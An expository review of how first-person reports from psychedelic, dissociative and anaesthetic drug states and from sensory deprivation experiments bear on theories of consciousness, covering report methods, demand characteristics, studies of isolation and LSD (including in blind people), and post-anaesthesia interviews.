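# What reports from psychedelic drugs and anaesthesia under sensory deprivation can show about consciousness

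## How a report of experience could support or count against a theory of consciousness

Consciousness science tries to explain how brain activity relates to experience. Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, so researchers depend heavily on what people tell them. Drugs that alter consciousness for minutes or hours have become one of their main tools. People who take psychedelics, or who receive ketamine or a general anaesthetic, often describe vivid scenes and feelings from periods when little reached them through the senses. Some were lying in a dark room with their eyes shut, while others were in a bright, noisy room that their brains had stopped registering.

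Such descriptions bear on what the person experienced, if anything, and on whether theories of consciousness are right about what a brain needs to have experience. Judging a theory from a description takes several steps. Everyday words such as "unconscious" and "awake" are too coarse for this, because they group together things that can occur separately.

### Experience, responsiveness and connection

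Experience here means any subjective experience, such as a dream, a toothache or a vague unease. A person is conscious when there is something it is like to be that person at that moment.

Anaesthetists have long used responsiveness, meaning outward behaviour such as squeezing a hand on command, as a rough stand-in for consciousness. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* explains that to obey a command, a person has to perceive it, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working path to the muscles. If any one of these fails, the person does not respond. A patient with locked-in syndrome, or one whose muscles a drug has paralysed, can be fully aware but unable to show it.

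In connected consciousness, a person's experience includes their surroundings or the state of their body. In disconnected consciousness, the brain generates the experience from within, as in an ordinary dream. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, also classify unconsciousness as disconnected, since a person with no experience is unaware of their surroundings too. Evidence that someone was unaware of their surroundings therefore does not show whether they were dreaming or had no experience.

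A person can be asleep and still have connected consciousness, meaning that something outside them shapes what they experience. *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia* (Cecconi, Montupil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sleeping boy who dreams of eating pizza while the sound of a nearby cat enters his dream.

### Two ways of being cut off

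Sensory deprivation uses a dark room, a blindfold or a flotation tank to reduce the external stimuli that reach the senses. In sensory disconnection, stimuli still reach the eyes, ears and skin but do not enter the person's experience. Someone in a flotation tank would hear a knock on the lid, whereas a patient under anaesthesia may hear nothing of a conversation a metre away.

The patient's brain does process some of that conversation. According to *A two-system theory of sensory-evoked brain responses*, the early electrical response of the primary sensory cortex survives general anaesthesia, while a later response that spreads widely over the cortex disappears. In humans, propofol and nitrous oxide weaken the widespread response. Researchers don't yet know where the signal is lost. Cecconi and colleagues designed a brain-imaging study to find out whether the block begins in the thalamus,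 a relay deep in the brain, or between the primary auditory cortex and the areas it feeds.

A vivid vision in a flotation tank is evidence that experience needs little sensory input, but the tank leaves the brain's ability to process input intact. Under ketamine, the brain receives plenty of input but fails to use it, so a vivid dream can also provide evidence about which brain processes experience does not require.

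### Three classes of drug

Classic psychedelics such as LSD, psilocybin and DMT act mainly by activating the serotonin 2A receptor. Timmermann, Bauer and colleagues point out in *A neurophenomenological approach to non-ordinary states of consciousness* that these drugs change perception, emotion and thought without loss of awareness at commonly used doses. Someone on psilocybin can usually talk while the effects last. If they close their eyes, they undergo mild sensory deprivation but remain connected to their surroundings.

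Dissociative anaesthetics, chiefly ketamine and phencyclidine, block the NMDA receptor, through which the transmitter glutamate excites nerve cells. Ketamine's effects depend strongly on dose. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) gives rough ranges for injection into a vein: pain relief and mild changes in perception at 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, marked detachment from body and surroundings at 0.5 to 1, and unresponsiveness at 1 to 2. The cortex stays active even at the top of that range, and many people report long dreams when they wake.

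Propofol, the most common drug for surgical anaesthesia, strengthens inhibition in the brain by acting on GABA-A receptors. It sedates people and then makes them unresponsive, usually without the perceptual disturbances that ketamine causes. *Effects of ketamine and propofol on muscarinic plateau potentials* notes that these receptor actions do not fully account for the change in consciousness. Xenon gas, like ketamine, blocks NMDA receptors, but Chauhan and Khan describe its effect on the brain's electrical activity as closer to that of conventional anaesthetics than to ketamine's.

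Whether ketamine is a psychedelic is disputed. In *Defining 'psychedelic'*, Ostrand, Nour and colleagues (2026) want to settle the question by the experience a drug produces rather than the receptor it acts on. They had 206 people who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and MDMA at least three times each rate 18 statements for each drug. From the ratings alone, a computer program identified the right drug 80 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Visions and psychological insight distinguished psilocybin, and dissociation distinguished ketamine. The result is less striking because experts had chosen the 18 statements for their power to tell the three drugs apart, and because the profiles began to overlap at the highest doses. It still supports a caution from Fort, Costines and colleagues, in *Classification schemes of altered states of consciousness*, that the method used to bring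 on a state does not define the state. People under ketamine, for example, can be in quite different conditions.

### Kinds of report

The simplest kind of report is a free description, in which people answer an open question in their own words. The question suggests few ideas to them, but the descriptions are hard to compare, and people leave out what they don't think is worth mentioning.

A structured interview puts the same questions to everyone. The one by Cecconi and colleagues has six, beginning with whether the volunteer had any sensations or thoughts before waking and whether they heard the tones the researchers had been playing. Reporting sensations or thoughts but no tones counts as disconnected consciousness. The researchers can check these answers against later ones. If a volunteer denies hearing any tones but then says there were two different ones, the researchers have reason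 to doubt the denial.

Scheinin and colleagues gave healthy men propofol or dexmedetomidine (a sedative with a more sleep-like action), woke them while the drug was still flowing, and had two judges classify transcripts of what they said. Some men recalled nothing. Others gave what researchers call white reports, in which they had a strong impression of having experienced something but could not recall any content. When a report had content, the judges separated awareness of the actual surroundings from experience the brain had generated itself. The second category included memory incorporation, in which things the man had met before the drug took hold, such as the laboratory or a member of staff, appeared in a dream. A report counted as awareness only if it included something verifiable that the man could not have expected. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced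 unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* states that the unresponsiveness produced in volunteer studies like this one corresponds to moderate sedation. This limits what such studies can show about surgery.

Questionnaires turn experience into numbers, which makes large comparisons possible. They also supply the vocabulary, so a person who would never have spoken of floating in space may rate it 70 out of 100 when the item appears on a screen. Timmermann and colleagues regard untrained first-person reports as unreliable and recommend long interviews by a skilled interviewer, sometimes with participants who have practised observing their own minds. Such interviews should bring out more detail, but they also give the interviewer more chances to lead the participant.

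Any of these reports can be immediate, made during the state or within moments of its end, or delayed, made from memory minutes to years later. Ostrand and colleagues, for example, collected ratings of experiences up to six months old, or older for the most intense ones. Delay is sometimes unavoidable, because an unresponsive person cannot report until the state is over. Fort and colleagues add that some people realise only afterwards that their mind had changed, and not the world.

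### What five theories require

In 2022, proponents of rival theories of consciousness publicly debated what each theory needs and what would refute it. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, contains the debaters' statements and one from Anil Seth, who could not attend.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene presented, information becomes conscious when a widespread network of neurons with long connections, including some in prefrontal and parietal cortex, amplifies it and makes it available to the rest of the brain. Dehaene calls this sudden change ignition. It can happen without an external stimulus, as when someone with closed eyes recalls a memory.

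Integrated information theory starts from the properties that every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and describes the kind of physical system that could account for them. The parts of such a system affect one another so that the whole has causal powers beyond those of its parts. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures the extent of this. Melanie Boly and other proponents look for that system mainly in the rear half of the cortex.

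Stephen Fleming spoke for higher-order theories, which hold that a person consciously sees a red apple only if the brain also represents or monitors its own visual representation of the apple in some way. Versions differ over how detailed the monitoring has to be.

Recurrent processing theory came from recordings of the visual system. Victor Lamme holds that the first sweep of signals from lower to higher areas is unconscious, however far it travels, and that experience arises when higher areas send signals back. Loops within the sensory cortex may be enough for experience, even without attention or the ability to report it.

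On predictive processing accounts, the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and uses the errors to correct its guesses, and a person's experience is the current best guess. Seth does not yet offer this as a full theory of when consciousness is present, which makes it harder to test against cases where consciousness is present or absent.

### Four steps from a sentence to a theory

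Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, put the logic of testing such theories in formal terms. An experiment yields a set of data, *o*, which includes both brain recordings and whatever the person said or did. The experimenter uses the data to infer one experience, inf(*o*). The theory uses them, typically the brain recordings, to predict a range of possible experiences, pred(*o*). If inf(*o*) lies outside pred(*o*), the theory is false, provided that the inference was right. With drugs, that proviso carries most of the weight. It breaks down into four claims:

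1. Someone says that they had an experience.
2. The experience occurred.
3. It occurred at a particular time and had a particular content.
4. The brain at that time had, or lacked, the feature that a theory names.

In an invented case, a volunteer receives 1.5 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram in a single injection while electrodes on her scalp record her brain activity. Within a minute or so she stops responding. Later she opens her eyes, and when the researcher asks what was going through her mind, she describes gliding over a red landscape with rivers.

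She does seem to have said this, but she might have said something different unprompted. The consent form may have mentioned vivid dreams, and a researcher is leaning over the bed with a recorder. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Reports can also leave experiences out, because people are often reluctant to report something vague. A volunteer who had only a dim sense of colour might answer "nothing".

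Even if she is sincere, she may be confabulating, that is, filling a gap in memory with something that did not happen. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?*, mention that people commonly tend to confabulate just after waking from sleep or anaesthesia, but they place the burden of proof on anyone who would dismiss dream reports for that reason. If she had repeated a sentence that someone spoke while she lay still, the researcher could check it against a recording. But nothing outside her can confirm that she experienced a red landscape, and the same is true of disconnected experiences in general.

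Suppose next that she did experience the landscape. She may have done so only in the last minute or two before she opened her eyes. Chauhan and Khan treat emergence from ketamine as a separate phase, with its own dreams and hallucinations. Cecconi and colleagues similarly have to account in their analysis for the time that passed before the volunteer responded again, because a report is more likely to describe the moments just before waking than those 20 minutes earlier. The content of a report does little to establish when the experience happened. If the rivers resemble a poster on the laboratory wall, we can tell where the image came from but not when she experienced it.

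An error of a few minutes in timing the experience can then spoil the comparison with brain activity. After a large injection of ketamine, slow waves alternate with bursts of fast activity, and the fast activity later becomes steadier. Measures of the signal's complexity swing between low and high before they settle near the waking level. If a researcher matches the landscape to a low-complexity stretch when it really came during the settled phase, they will wrongly conclude that the experience occurred while complexity was low.

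The recording may not measure the feature that the theory says consciousness depends on. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain. Higher-order theorists have not settled which brain area does the monitoring, so if one area is inactive, they can attribute the monitoring to another. A lack of ignition in response to sounds would not count against the workspace theory either, because the volunteer was seeing a landscape, not hearing sounds, and the theory allows ignition to start without an outside stimulus.

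Small doubts add up. A researcher who is 90 per cent sure of each of the four claims, given the ones before it, should be only about 66 per cent sure of all four.

Kleiner and Hoel raise a more radical difficulty, which would remain even if the volunteer's memory were perfect. Any system whose reports agree with a theory's predictions could be replaced by one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs but works differently inside. For instance, a network without feedback loops could replace one that has them. The experimenter would infer the same experience from the same reports, but a theory whose predictions depend on internal workings might now predict a different one. If inferences and predictions draw on independent data, some possible system therefore refutes almost any theory of this kind. If predictions are instead tied strictly to reports, the two can never conflict, and the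 theory becomes untestable. Ganesh (2020) replied in *No Substitute for Functionalism* with a proof that no such replacements exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which define consciousness by what a system does. The volunteer has a human brain under a drug, not an engineered substitute, so her case does not raise the problem in its sharpest form. But the argument shows how much every such test depends on the assumption that reports track experience.

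### Why silence weighs less than a report

A theory of consciousness may be wrong that a feature is necessary for experience, or wrong that it is sufficient. One sound report of experience from a time when the feature was absent would show that it isn't necessary. To show that it isn't sufficient, a researcher needs a case in which the feature was present without experience, but no report can directly establish that experience was absent. As Nilsen and colleagues observe, one cannot experience non-experience. A person who reports nothing, or who says "there was nothing", could have had an experience and forgotten it.

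A report can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. In a hypothetical case, people who have an experience under a certain drug report it half the time, and people who have none falsely report one 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who starts out 50 per cent confident that someone had an experience should become 91 per cent confident if she hears a report and 34 per cent confident if she doesn't. If the drug damages memory so badly that people report only one experience in five, the absence of a report should lower her confidence only to 46 per cent. Reports are the stronger evidence as long as forgetting is more common than confabulation, but the reverse would be true if a drug made people invent experiences more often than forget them.

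Theorists in the debate proposed possible refutations of their own theories, some relying on reports of experience and others on its absence. Fleming said he would have to reformulate higher-order theory if people still claimed to be aware of a content after the brain's monitoring of it was knocked out. Boly said integrated information theory would be in serious trouble if approximations of Φ turned out higher during generalised seizures, when people lose consciousness. Nilsen and colleagues would ask how anyone knows that consciousness is absent. They point out that in sleep and anaesthesia, the usual grounds for thinking so are missing behaviour, missing memories and brain activity unlike that of waking.

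Lamme named two findings that would count against his theory: experience without recurrent processing, and recurrent processing without experience. To establish the second, researchers would first have to rule out failures of attention and working memory, because he thinks people can have experiences that they don't attend to or remember well enough to report. Ruling out forgetting alone is therefore not enough to test his theory. Dehaene calls a state conscious only if it is reportable in some form, and the debate produced no agreed reason to prefer either standard.

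A report of experience gives a theory some support when it occurs together with the feature the theory links to consciousness, but the same report often supports several theories. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, stays high in people who are unresponsive under ketamine and later describe dreams. Proponents of integrated information theory developed the measure and count this result in the theory's favour. Mudrik and colleagues reply that the same results fit the workspace theory. A report can support one theory over another only if it comes from a state for which their predictions differ.

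To find out what distinguishes having experience from having none, researchers need at least one state that really has none, and for decades many have used deep sleep and general anaesthesia. Nilsen and colleagues think this risks circularity. If scientists assume that anaesthesia abolishes experience, build a theory around the brain changes they find there, and then credit the theory with explaining why anaesthesia abolishes experience, they have tested very little.

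## Experiments that cut off sensory input, with and without drugs

General anaesthesia takes away responsiveness, awareness of the surroundings and much of memory at once, so it is hard to tell which loss explains what a patient says afterwards. Isolation experiments change much less. The volunteers are awake and undrugged, and they can often describe an experience while they are having it. Researchers mean to change only what reaches the senses, but they also change what the volunteers expect, and much of the argument about these experiments has been over which change produced the reports.

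### Isolation alone

In the early 1950s Woodburn Heron, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, began paying students 20 dollars a day to do nothing. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, he was studying a practical problem, that men who watch an unchanging radar screen for hours tend to miss things. According to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, the funders of such research also had a less public motive, which was to study "brainwashing" after the forced confessions at Communist show trials.

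Heron published the first results with Bexton and Scott in 1954. *A qualitative analysis of sensory phenomena induced by perceptual deprivation* (Lloyd, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) describes how 22 male students lay on a comfortable bed in a lit cubicle, with breaks for meals and the toilet. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled touch, and the hum of fans covered other sounds. Many students had hoped to plan an essay in peace. They slept for some hours, then grew bored and irritable, and sang and whistled to themselves. Many lasted only two or three days.

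Some students saw dots and others saw whole landscapes. They also heard music or people speaking. There were reports of touch, such as an electric shock from an imaginary doorknob, and a few students felt that there were two of them. These things seemed to be out in the world. Some students pulled back from objects coming towards them, and others suspected the researchers of projecting pictures onto the goggles. Heron's team had set out to measure thinking and mood, so they first gathered these descriptions as anecdotes rather than as answers to a fixed question. Later researchers separated simple flashes and noises from complex scenes. A 1969 review, cited by Lloyd and colleagues, found that only 15 to 20 per cent of people in deprivation experiments reported anything complex.

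Lloyd and colleagues ran a much shorter experiment. Thirty-one psychology students, 27 of them women, each sat in an armchair for 30 minutes with half a ping-pong ball over each eye and white noise in their headphones. They spoke into a recorder whenever they noticed something. Ten heard planes, eight water, seven a waterfall and five voices. Most of what they saw was simpler, such as dark patches or coloured spots, though there were single reports of faces and a waterfall. About half described occasional bodily sensations, including floating, sinking and detachment from the body.

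White noise contains all audible frequencies at once, and so, roughly, does the sound of a waterfall or a jet taking off, so a student who heard a waterfall was probably misinterpreting the noise. The McGill team likewise found that visions were more common in uniform light than in complete darkness. Experiments with uniform light and noise therefore show that the brain can find patterns in input that has none, which is different from having an experience without input.

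Two other designs come closer to removing input, and both include a comparison condition. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* describes an experiment on two groups of volunteers, one prone to hallucinations in daily life and the other not. The volunteers completed a questionnaire about psychosis-like experiences at the start, after a period of seclusion and after near-total sensory deprivation. Scores rose after deprivation but did not change significantly after seclusion, so being alone does not explain the rise. The hallucination-prone group scored higher throughout, but deprivation raised both groups' scores by similar amounts.

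In a flotation tank, a person lies in shallow, very salty water at skin temperature, in darkness and silence. Floating also removes most of the pressure that lets people feel where their body ends. Hruby, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST*, had 50 healthy volunteers spend an hour in a tank and, on another occasion, an hour lying on a bed in a dark, quiet room. In questionnaires afterwards, people reported a more altered state in the tank, with less distinct body boundaries and a greater change in their sense of time. The bed session controls well for rest, darkness and boredom but poorly for expectation, because everybody could tell which session was the experimental one.

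### What the setting can produce

The psychiatrist Martin Orne suspected that much of the early sensory deprivation literature described people's reactions to the social setting of the experiment. A student who signs a legal release and sees a doctor nearby will expect something alarming to happen. Orne and Karl Scheibe tested this idea in 1964 in *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*.

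Twenty male students each spent four hours alone in a small, well-lit room with chairs, water, a sandwich and some optional sums. They wore no goggles or gloves, and nothing but the walls muffled their hearing. The two groups of ten differed only in how the experiment began. For one group, the experimenter wore a white coat, took a medical history and kept a tray of drugs and instruments in view, labelled "Emergency Tray". These students signed a form releasing the researchers from responsibility for harm. The experimenter encouraged them to report any unusual experiences and showed them a red panic button to press if they could not bear to continue. The other group met an experimenter in ordinary clothes, who told them they were the control group for a sensory deprivation study. They had no tray, form or button, and could knock on the window if they wanted to leave.

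The students who had seen the button showed more of the classic deprivation symptoms. They did worse on tests of thinking and perception afterwards and described more restlessness, disorientation and odd perceptions. Since neither group had gone without sensory input, the preparation must have produced the difference. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, returned to the question after people had come to regard isolation as good for them. This change complicates comparisons between frightening reports from the 1950s and blissful ones from flotation tanks today, because expectations have changed along with the equipment.

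Orne and Scheibe showed that a threatening setting is enough to produce some deprivation symptoms, but they had no group that was actually deprived, so they could not measure what deprivation adds. There is also some evidence that suggestion is not a complete explanation. When the McGill researchers proposed shapes for students to see, the students could not easily summon them. In a later study, *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, people prone to hallucinations were also more suggestible, but suggestibility did not itself predict who had unusual experiences. Anxiety did, and proneness to hallucinations was the best predictor. This is only moderate evidence against suggestion, because a suggestibility questionnaire measures how people differ from one another, and a panic button could lead everyone to report more unusual experiences.

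Lloyd and colleagues gave the students in their experiment clear cues about what to expect. They told each student beforehand that some people hear sounds in white noise and have other sensory experiences, that this is completely normal, and that the study was about how common it is. They also gave a questionnaire on social desirability, as a rough measure of willingness to go along with others. But every student heard the introduction before the half-hour session, so we cannot say how many of the ten planes students would have reported without it.

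Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, proposed ways to test whether participants' reports come from expectation. One is to describe the procedure to people who will not undergo it and ask what they think would happen to them if they did. If their guesses match the reports of real participants, expectation could have produced those reports. The reports could still be accurate, since people may guess correctly what isolation is like. A match therefore means that the reports alone can't show that isolation had an effect beyond expectation, but it doesn't rule out such an effect.

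Expectation can imitate drugs too. Olson, Suissa-Rocheleau and colleagues (2020), in *Tripping on Nothing*, gave 33 people a placebo and told them it was a drug resembling psilocybin. The participants spent four hours together in a room with music, paintings and coloured lights, and believed that nobody was getting a placebo. Confederates of the researchers acted out the effects. By the end, 61 per cent had reported feeling something. Several saw the paintings move, and one felt the effects return in a wave after she had come down. A few people gave ratings as high as those typical of moderate or high doses of psilocybin. Because the researchers used as many cues as they could, the result is an upper estimate of what expectation does in a normal drug trial.

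People who have taken a real psychedelic may be even more open to such cues. In *LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers* (2015), Carhart-Harris, Kaelen and colleagues gave ten volunteers LSD on one day and placebo on another, and read them suggestions, for example to imagine that a hand was growing heavy. The volunteers rated the imagined experiences as more lifelike on LSD. The sample is tiny, and volunteers can usually tell LSD from placebo, so their expectations could have influenced the ratings. Still, *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* mentions a similar finding for isolation, where up to seven days without normal sight, sound and touch made people more suggestible. Someone who takes LSD in a dark tank may therefore be unusually responsive to whatever the researcher said beforehand, and a related problem arises with patients who hear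 a suggestion before surgery.

### Varying the drug and the input separately

Suppose a volunteer takes a drug, lies in a dark room and reports seeing a city of glass. The drug or the darkness alone might have caused the vision, or the drug might have caused it only because the room was dark. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to test both a placebo and the drug, each with normal and with reduced sensory input. All four groups should hear the same instructions.

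In an invented example, people on placebo rate the vividness of their imagery at an average of 5 out of 100 in a normal room and 15 in the dark. People on the drug in a normal room average 40, which is 35 points more than on placebo. If the drug and darkness act independently, the drug should also add 35 points in the dark, for an average of 50. An average of 80 there would mean that darkness strengthens the drug's effect, and an average of 20 would mean that darkness weakens it. Telling these cases apart requires all four groups.

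The design also works less well with drugs that disconnect people from their surroundings. A person on a large dose of ketamine is cut off whether the lights are on or not, so changing the room makes little difference. The drug also alters the brain in many other ways. Researchers therefore can't attribute a dream under ketamine to missing input, because everyone who had the missing input also had the other changes. The four-way comparison works best at low doses, when people are still in touch with the room. At high doses, it would be better to compare the drug with another, such as propofol, that disconnects people through a different mechanism. If two drugs cut people off equally but lead to very different dreams, disconnection alone doesn't explain the dreams.

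No study has tested all four combinations of drug or no drug with isolation or no isolation well, but one from the 1960s tested three of them and another tested two. Goldberger (1966), in *Cognitive Test Performance Under LSD-25, Placebo and Isolation*, set out to test the idea, popular at the time, that isolation and LSD have similar effects. He recruited 42 unemployed actors, reasoning that they had time and could describe things well. Fourteen took 100 micrograms of LSD, 14 took a placebo, and 14 lay on a bed for eight hours with eyecups that let in only diffuse light and with white noise in their ears. The LSD and placebo groups spent the day in a dim, quiet room with a series of interviewers.

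The two experiences had little in common. People on LSD were significantly more likely than those in isolation to answer yes to 35 of 47 questions about typical LSD symptoms. The experiences overlapped only in losing track of time, trouble concentrating, blank periods and imagery, and these effects were more intense on LSD. LSD impaired performance on nearly all the mental tests, while isolation impaired it on none. Goldberger admits that the placebo group made a strict comparison, because its members were about as bored as the people in isolation. He also acknowledges that weeks of isolation, or a far smaller dose of LSD, might have narrowed the gap.

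Goldberger thinks that isolation weakens a person's ability to keep up their own train of thought, but that any task from outside restores ordinary thinking at once. This would explain the normal test scores, because the tests would have ended the state they were supposed to measure. The McGill students had noticed something similar when their visions disappeared as they multiplied numbers in their heads. If Goldberger is right, asking people to report during isolation may have the same effect, and live reports would then understate how far people's minds drift when nobody is questioning them.

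Pollard, Bakker and colleagues (1960) combined drugs with isolation in *Controlled Sensory Input*. Eight college students, four men and four women, each took psilocybin, LSD, a placebo and the dissociative anaesthetic phencyclidine (trade name Sernyl) in separate sessions. The year before, Luby, Cohen and colleagues had described Sernyl in *Study of a New Schizophrenomimetic Drug* as a drug that imitates schizophrenia, so there was good reason to expect a dramatic result.

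In each session the student drank a cherry-flavoured syrup and lay on a foam pad, loosely strapped down, with mitts on the hands and white noise in the ears. A milky plastic dome 12 inches above the eyes blocked everything but light. The student heard all the instructions on tape, including a statement that the drink might or might not contain a drug and a request to mention any unusual feelings. The three hours included several rounds of taped mental tests, 45 minutes of only noise and diffuse light, a set of questions about symptoms, and half an hour of ambiguous sounds and other stimuli.

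Psilocybin and LSD both produced a wide range of hallucinations and delusions under sensory deprivation. All eight students found psilocybin pleasant and LSD unpleasant. On Sernyl they noticed almost nothing apart from slight changes in how their bodies felt. When the researchers took them out of the apparatus, and they saw the room and moved their limbs, they immediately noticed distortions, especially in their sense of where their bodies were.

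Cohen, Luby and colleagues also found that isolation weakened the disturbances Sernyl caused, in *Combined Sernyl and Sensory Deprivation* (1960). If Sernyl worked simply by cutting people off from sensory input, one would expect isolation to strengthen those disturbances. The result fits better with the idea that the drug interferes with how the brain handles incoming signals, so that it causes less disturbance when few signals come in.

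Pollard and colleagues suggest instead that Sernyl reduces sensory activity, much as the apparatus did, so the students had no way to notice the change. The drug may then have altered their experience all along without their knowing, as someone may not notice a numb foot until they stand up. The two readings disagree about whether anything was wrong with the students' experience under the dome, and the reports don't settle it. Pollard and colleagues proposed an experiment that might have helped, in which people on Sernyl would have to keep moving their arms and legs during isolation.

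The study has other weaknesses. No student took any of the drugs in a normal room, so the only comparison between isolation and ordinary input comes from the moment of release, three hours after the drink, when the drug may have been acting more strongly than before. Every student also took the drugs in the same order, with Sernyl last, after they had learned from two earlier sessions what a powerful drug feels like. The experimenter also knew what was in each drink.

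| | Input close to normal | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|
| No active drug | Goldberger: placebo, 14 people | Goldberger: no drug, 14 people; Pollard and colleagues: placebo, 8 people |
| Active drug | Goldberger: LSD, 14 people | Pollard and colleagues: LSD, psilocybin and Sernyl, 8 people |

Both studies used LSD, but the gaps in one can't safely be filled from the other, because the doses differed by half, one group consisted of actors and the other of students, and the researchers asked different questions. Goldberger's near-normal room was also dim and quiet. LSD and psilocybin produce plenty of experience when there is little to see, whereas the effects of Sernyl on waking people seem to depend more on sensory input. *Neural mechanisms of psychedelic visual imagery* reports a compatible result from scans of people on psilocybin with their eyes closed.

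The best-known reports of taking drugs in sensory isolation come from John Lilly, an American physician who built the first flotation tank in 1954. He used tanks without drugs for about ten years, then began taking LSD in them in the 1960s and ketamine in the 1970s. Eventually he injected ketamine repeatedly over long periods. He described leaving his body and meeting other beings, and came to believe that a cosmic organisation was arranging coincidences on Earth.

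Lilly knew the tank well, so he could compare a session on ketamine with many sober ones, but he had no other safeguard. He chose the dose, took it, always knew what he had taken, interpreted the result himself and often wrote about it years later. He was also looking for the other minds he reported meeting. His accounts are evidence that a person can have elaborate experiences on ketamine in a dark tank, but they can't tell us what the tank contributed, because he made no systematic comparison with the same doses taken on a couch in daylight. The experiments with Sernyl suggest that the tank might not have strengthened the drug's effects.

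### Psychedelics in blind people

All the volunteers so far had been seeing and hearing for some twenty years or more before they went into isolation, and an hour or a week without input does not remove what they had learned. People who became totally blind have permanently lost visual input, and people blind from birth never had it. Both groups can help show whether visions depend on what the eyes are sending now or on what they sent in the past.

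In *Effects of a Hallucinogenic Agent in Totally Blind Subjects* (1963), Krill, Alpert and Ostfeld examined whether the visions people report on LSD begin in the retina, because Krill's team had earlier found changes there whenever sighted volunteers on LSD reported visions. They gave LSD and a placebo, on separate days and in random order, to 24 people who could not perceive light. Four had become blind by the age of two, and the other 20 in later childhood or afterwards. A medical student interviewed each person every half hour for three and a half hours.

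Thirteen people had visions on LSD according to the paper's text, or 14 according to one of its tables. Most saw spots, lights or flickers, and a few saw faces, people or furniture. Several of them had had their eyes surgically removed, so LSD visions do not need a retina or current input from the eye. Two other people had working retinas but dead optic nerves. Their retinas responded to LSD as those of sighted people had, but the two people saw nothing, so a drug effect in the eye is not enough to produce visions.

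None of the four people blind since infancy had visions, although all four reported unusual sounds and sensations of touch. If they had been as likely to have visions as the other 20 participants, there would have been about a 1.5 per cent chance that none of them did. This suggests that past sight is necessary, but whether participants already saw spots, flickers or colours in daily life despite their blindness predicted visions better. Sixteen of the 24 did, and 13 of these had visions on LSD. The other eight normally experienced a constant grey or black, and none of them had visions, although four had once been able to see.

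Having seen in the past was therefore not enough. The visual system apparently also had to be active already, and LSD made that activity more frequent and intense. None of the four people blind since infancy had such activity, so the study can't show whether they lacked visions because they had no visual memories or because their visual systems were inactive. The two may well be linked. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* describes how the loss of one sense can lead other senses to take over its areas of the cortex, and a visual cortex that has processed sound and touch since infancy may no longer be able to produce visions.

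The way the interviewer asked also matters. People were asked whether things seemed completely dark and, if not, what they were aware of, with follow-up questions about lights, faces and landscapes. Nobody given the placebo before LSD reported seeing anything on it. Three people given it after LSD did report visions, and two of them had seen more vivid ones on the drug. Reports of unreal sounds, touches, smells or tastes were more common. On placebo, 14 of the 24 people gave at least one such report, ten of them after they had already had LSD. Krill and colleagues emphasise how often their blind volunteers heard things on LSD compared with sighted people in other studies. That comparison deserves little weight, given how readily the same volunteers reported such things on placebo.

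The only detailed account of LSD use by someone blind from birth is *Synaesthetic hallucinations induced by psychedelic drugs in a congenitally blind man* (Dell'Erba, Brown and Proulx, 2018). The researchers interviewed a former rock musician, born two months early in 1948, whom they call Mr Blue Pentagon after the type of LSD he took regularly in the 1970s. He never had visual images on LSD. Music seemed to break up and echo, with each moment still sounding when the next began. Surfaces felt velvety and faces felt distorted under his fingers. At a party he could hear every word and recognise it as English, but could not understand it.

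Bach's third Brandenburg Concerto made him feel immersed in a waterfall. Asked what he meant, he said the feeling was "almost tactile" but so far outside his normal experience that he had no better way to describe it. Dell'Erba and colleagues compare this with people who learn to use devices that turn images into sound, and who also struggle to say which sense the resulting experience belongs to. They raise the possibility that he was experiencing something like a new sense, though one comparison with a waterfall is weak evidence for that. His difficulty also points to a weakness in the evidence about visions. He says he cannot imagine what light or dark would look like, so if LSD had given him a brief visual experience, it is not clear how he would have recognised it or what he could have called it.

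He was also recalling events from more than 40 years earlier, when he smoked a great deal of cannabis. Dell'Erba and colleagues point out that nobody has independently confirmed his experiences, or that he was blind from birth and not from soon afterwards. The two papers cover five early-blind LSD users, counting him and the four people in Krill's study. None of the five had visions, so LSD probably draws on a visual system that sight has already shaped. One convincing exception would show that past sight isn't necessary.

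## What people report on waking from anaesthesia

Surgical patients can describe an experience within minutes of waking, whereas Mr Blue Pentagon described his LSD trips some 40 years after he took them. Researchers still depend on memory, because patients usually can't describe the experience while it is happening. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies from 1921 to 2024, with 87,866 participants. Of these studies, 130 dealt with adult patients, 11 with children and 16 with healthy volunteers who were not having an operation. The share of participants who recalled a dream ranged from 0% to 100% across studies.

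### The Brice interview

The most common way to ask patients what they experienced under anaesthesia is a short interview that dates from a 1970 study by Brice, Hetherington and Utting. A third of the studies of adult patients used a modified version of it. The World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists describes a version in which the interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing they remember on waking, and whether they dreamed or had any other experience in between. The interviewer also asks for the worst and second-worst things about the operation.

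Anaesthetists use the interview mainly to detect intraoperative awareness, in which a patient remembers real events from the operation, such as something the surgeon said. The first two answers show where the gap in the patient's memory begins and ends. If the patient remembers anything in between, the interviewer has to decide whether it was a dream or a real event in the operating theatre.

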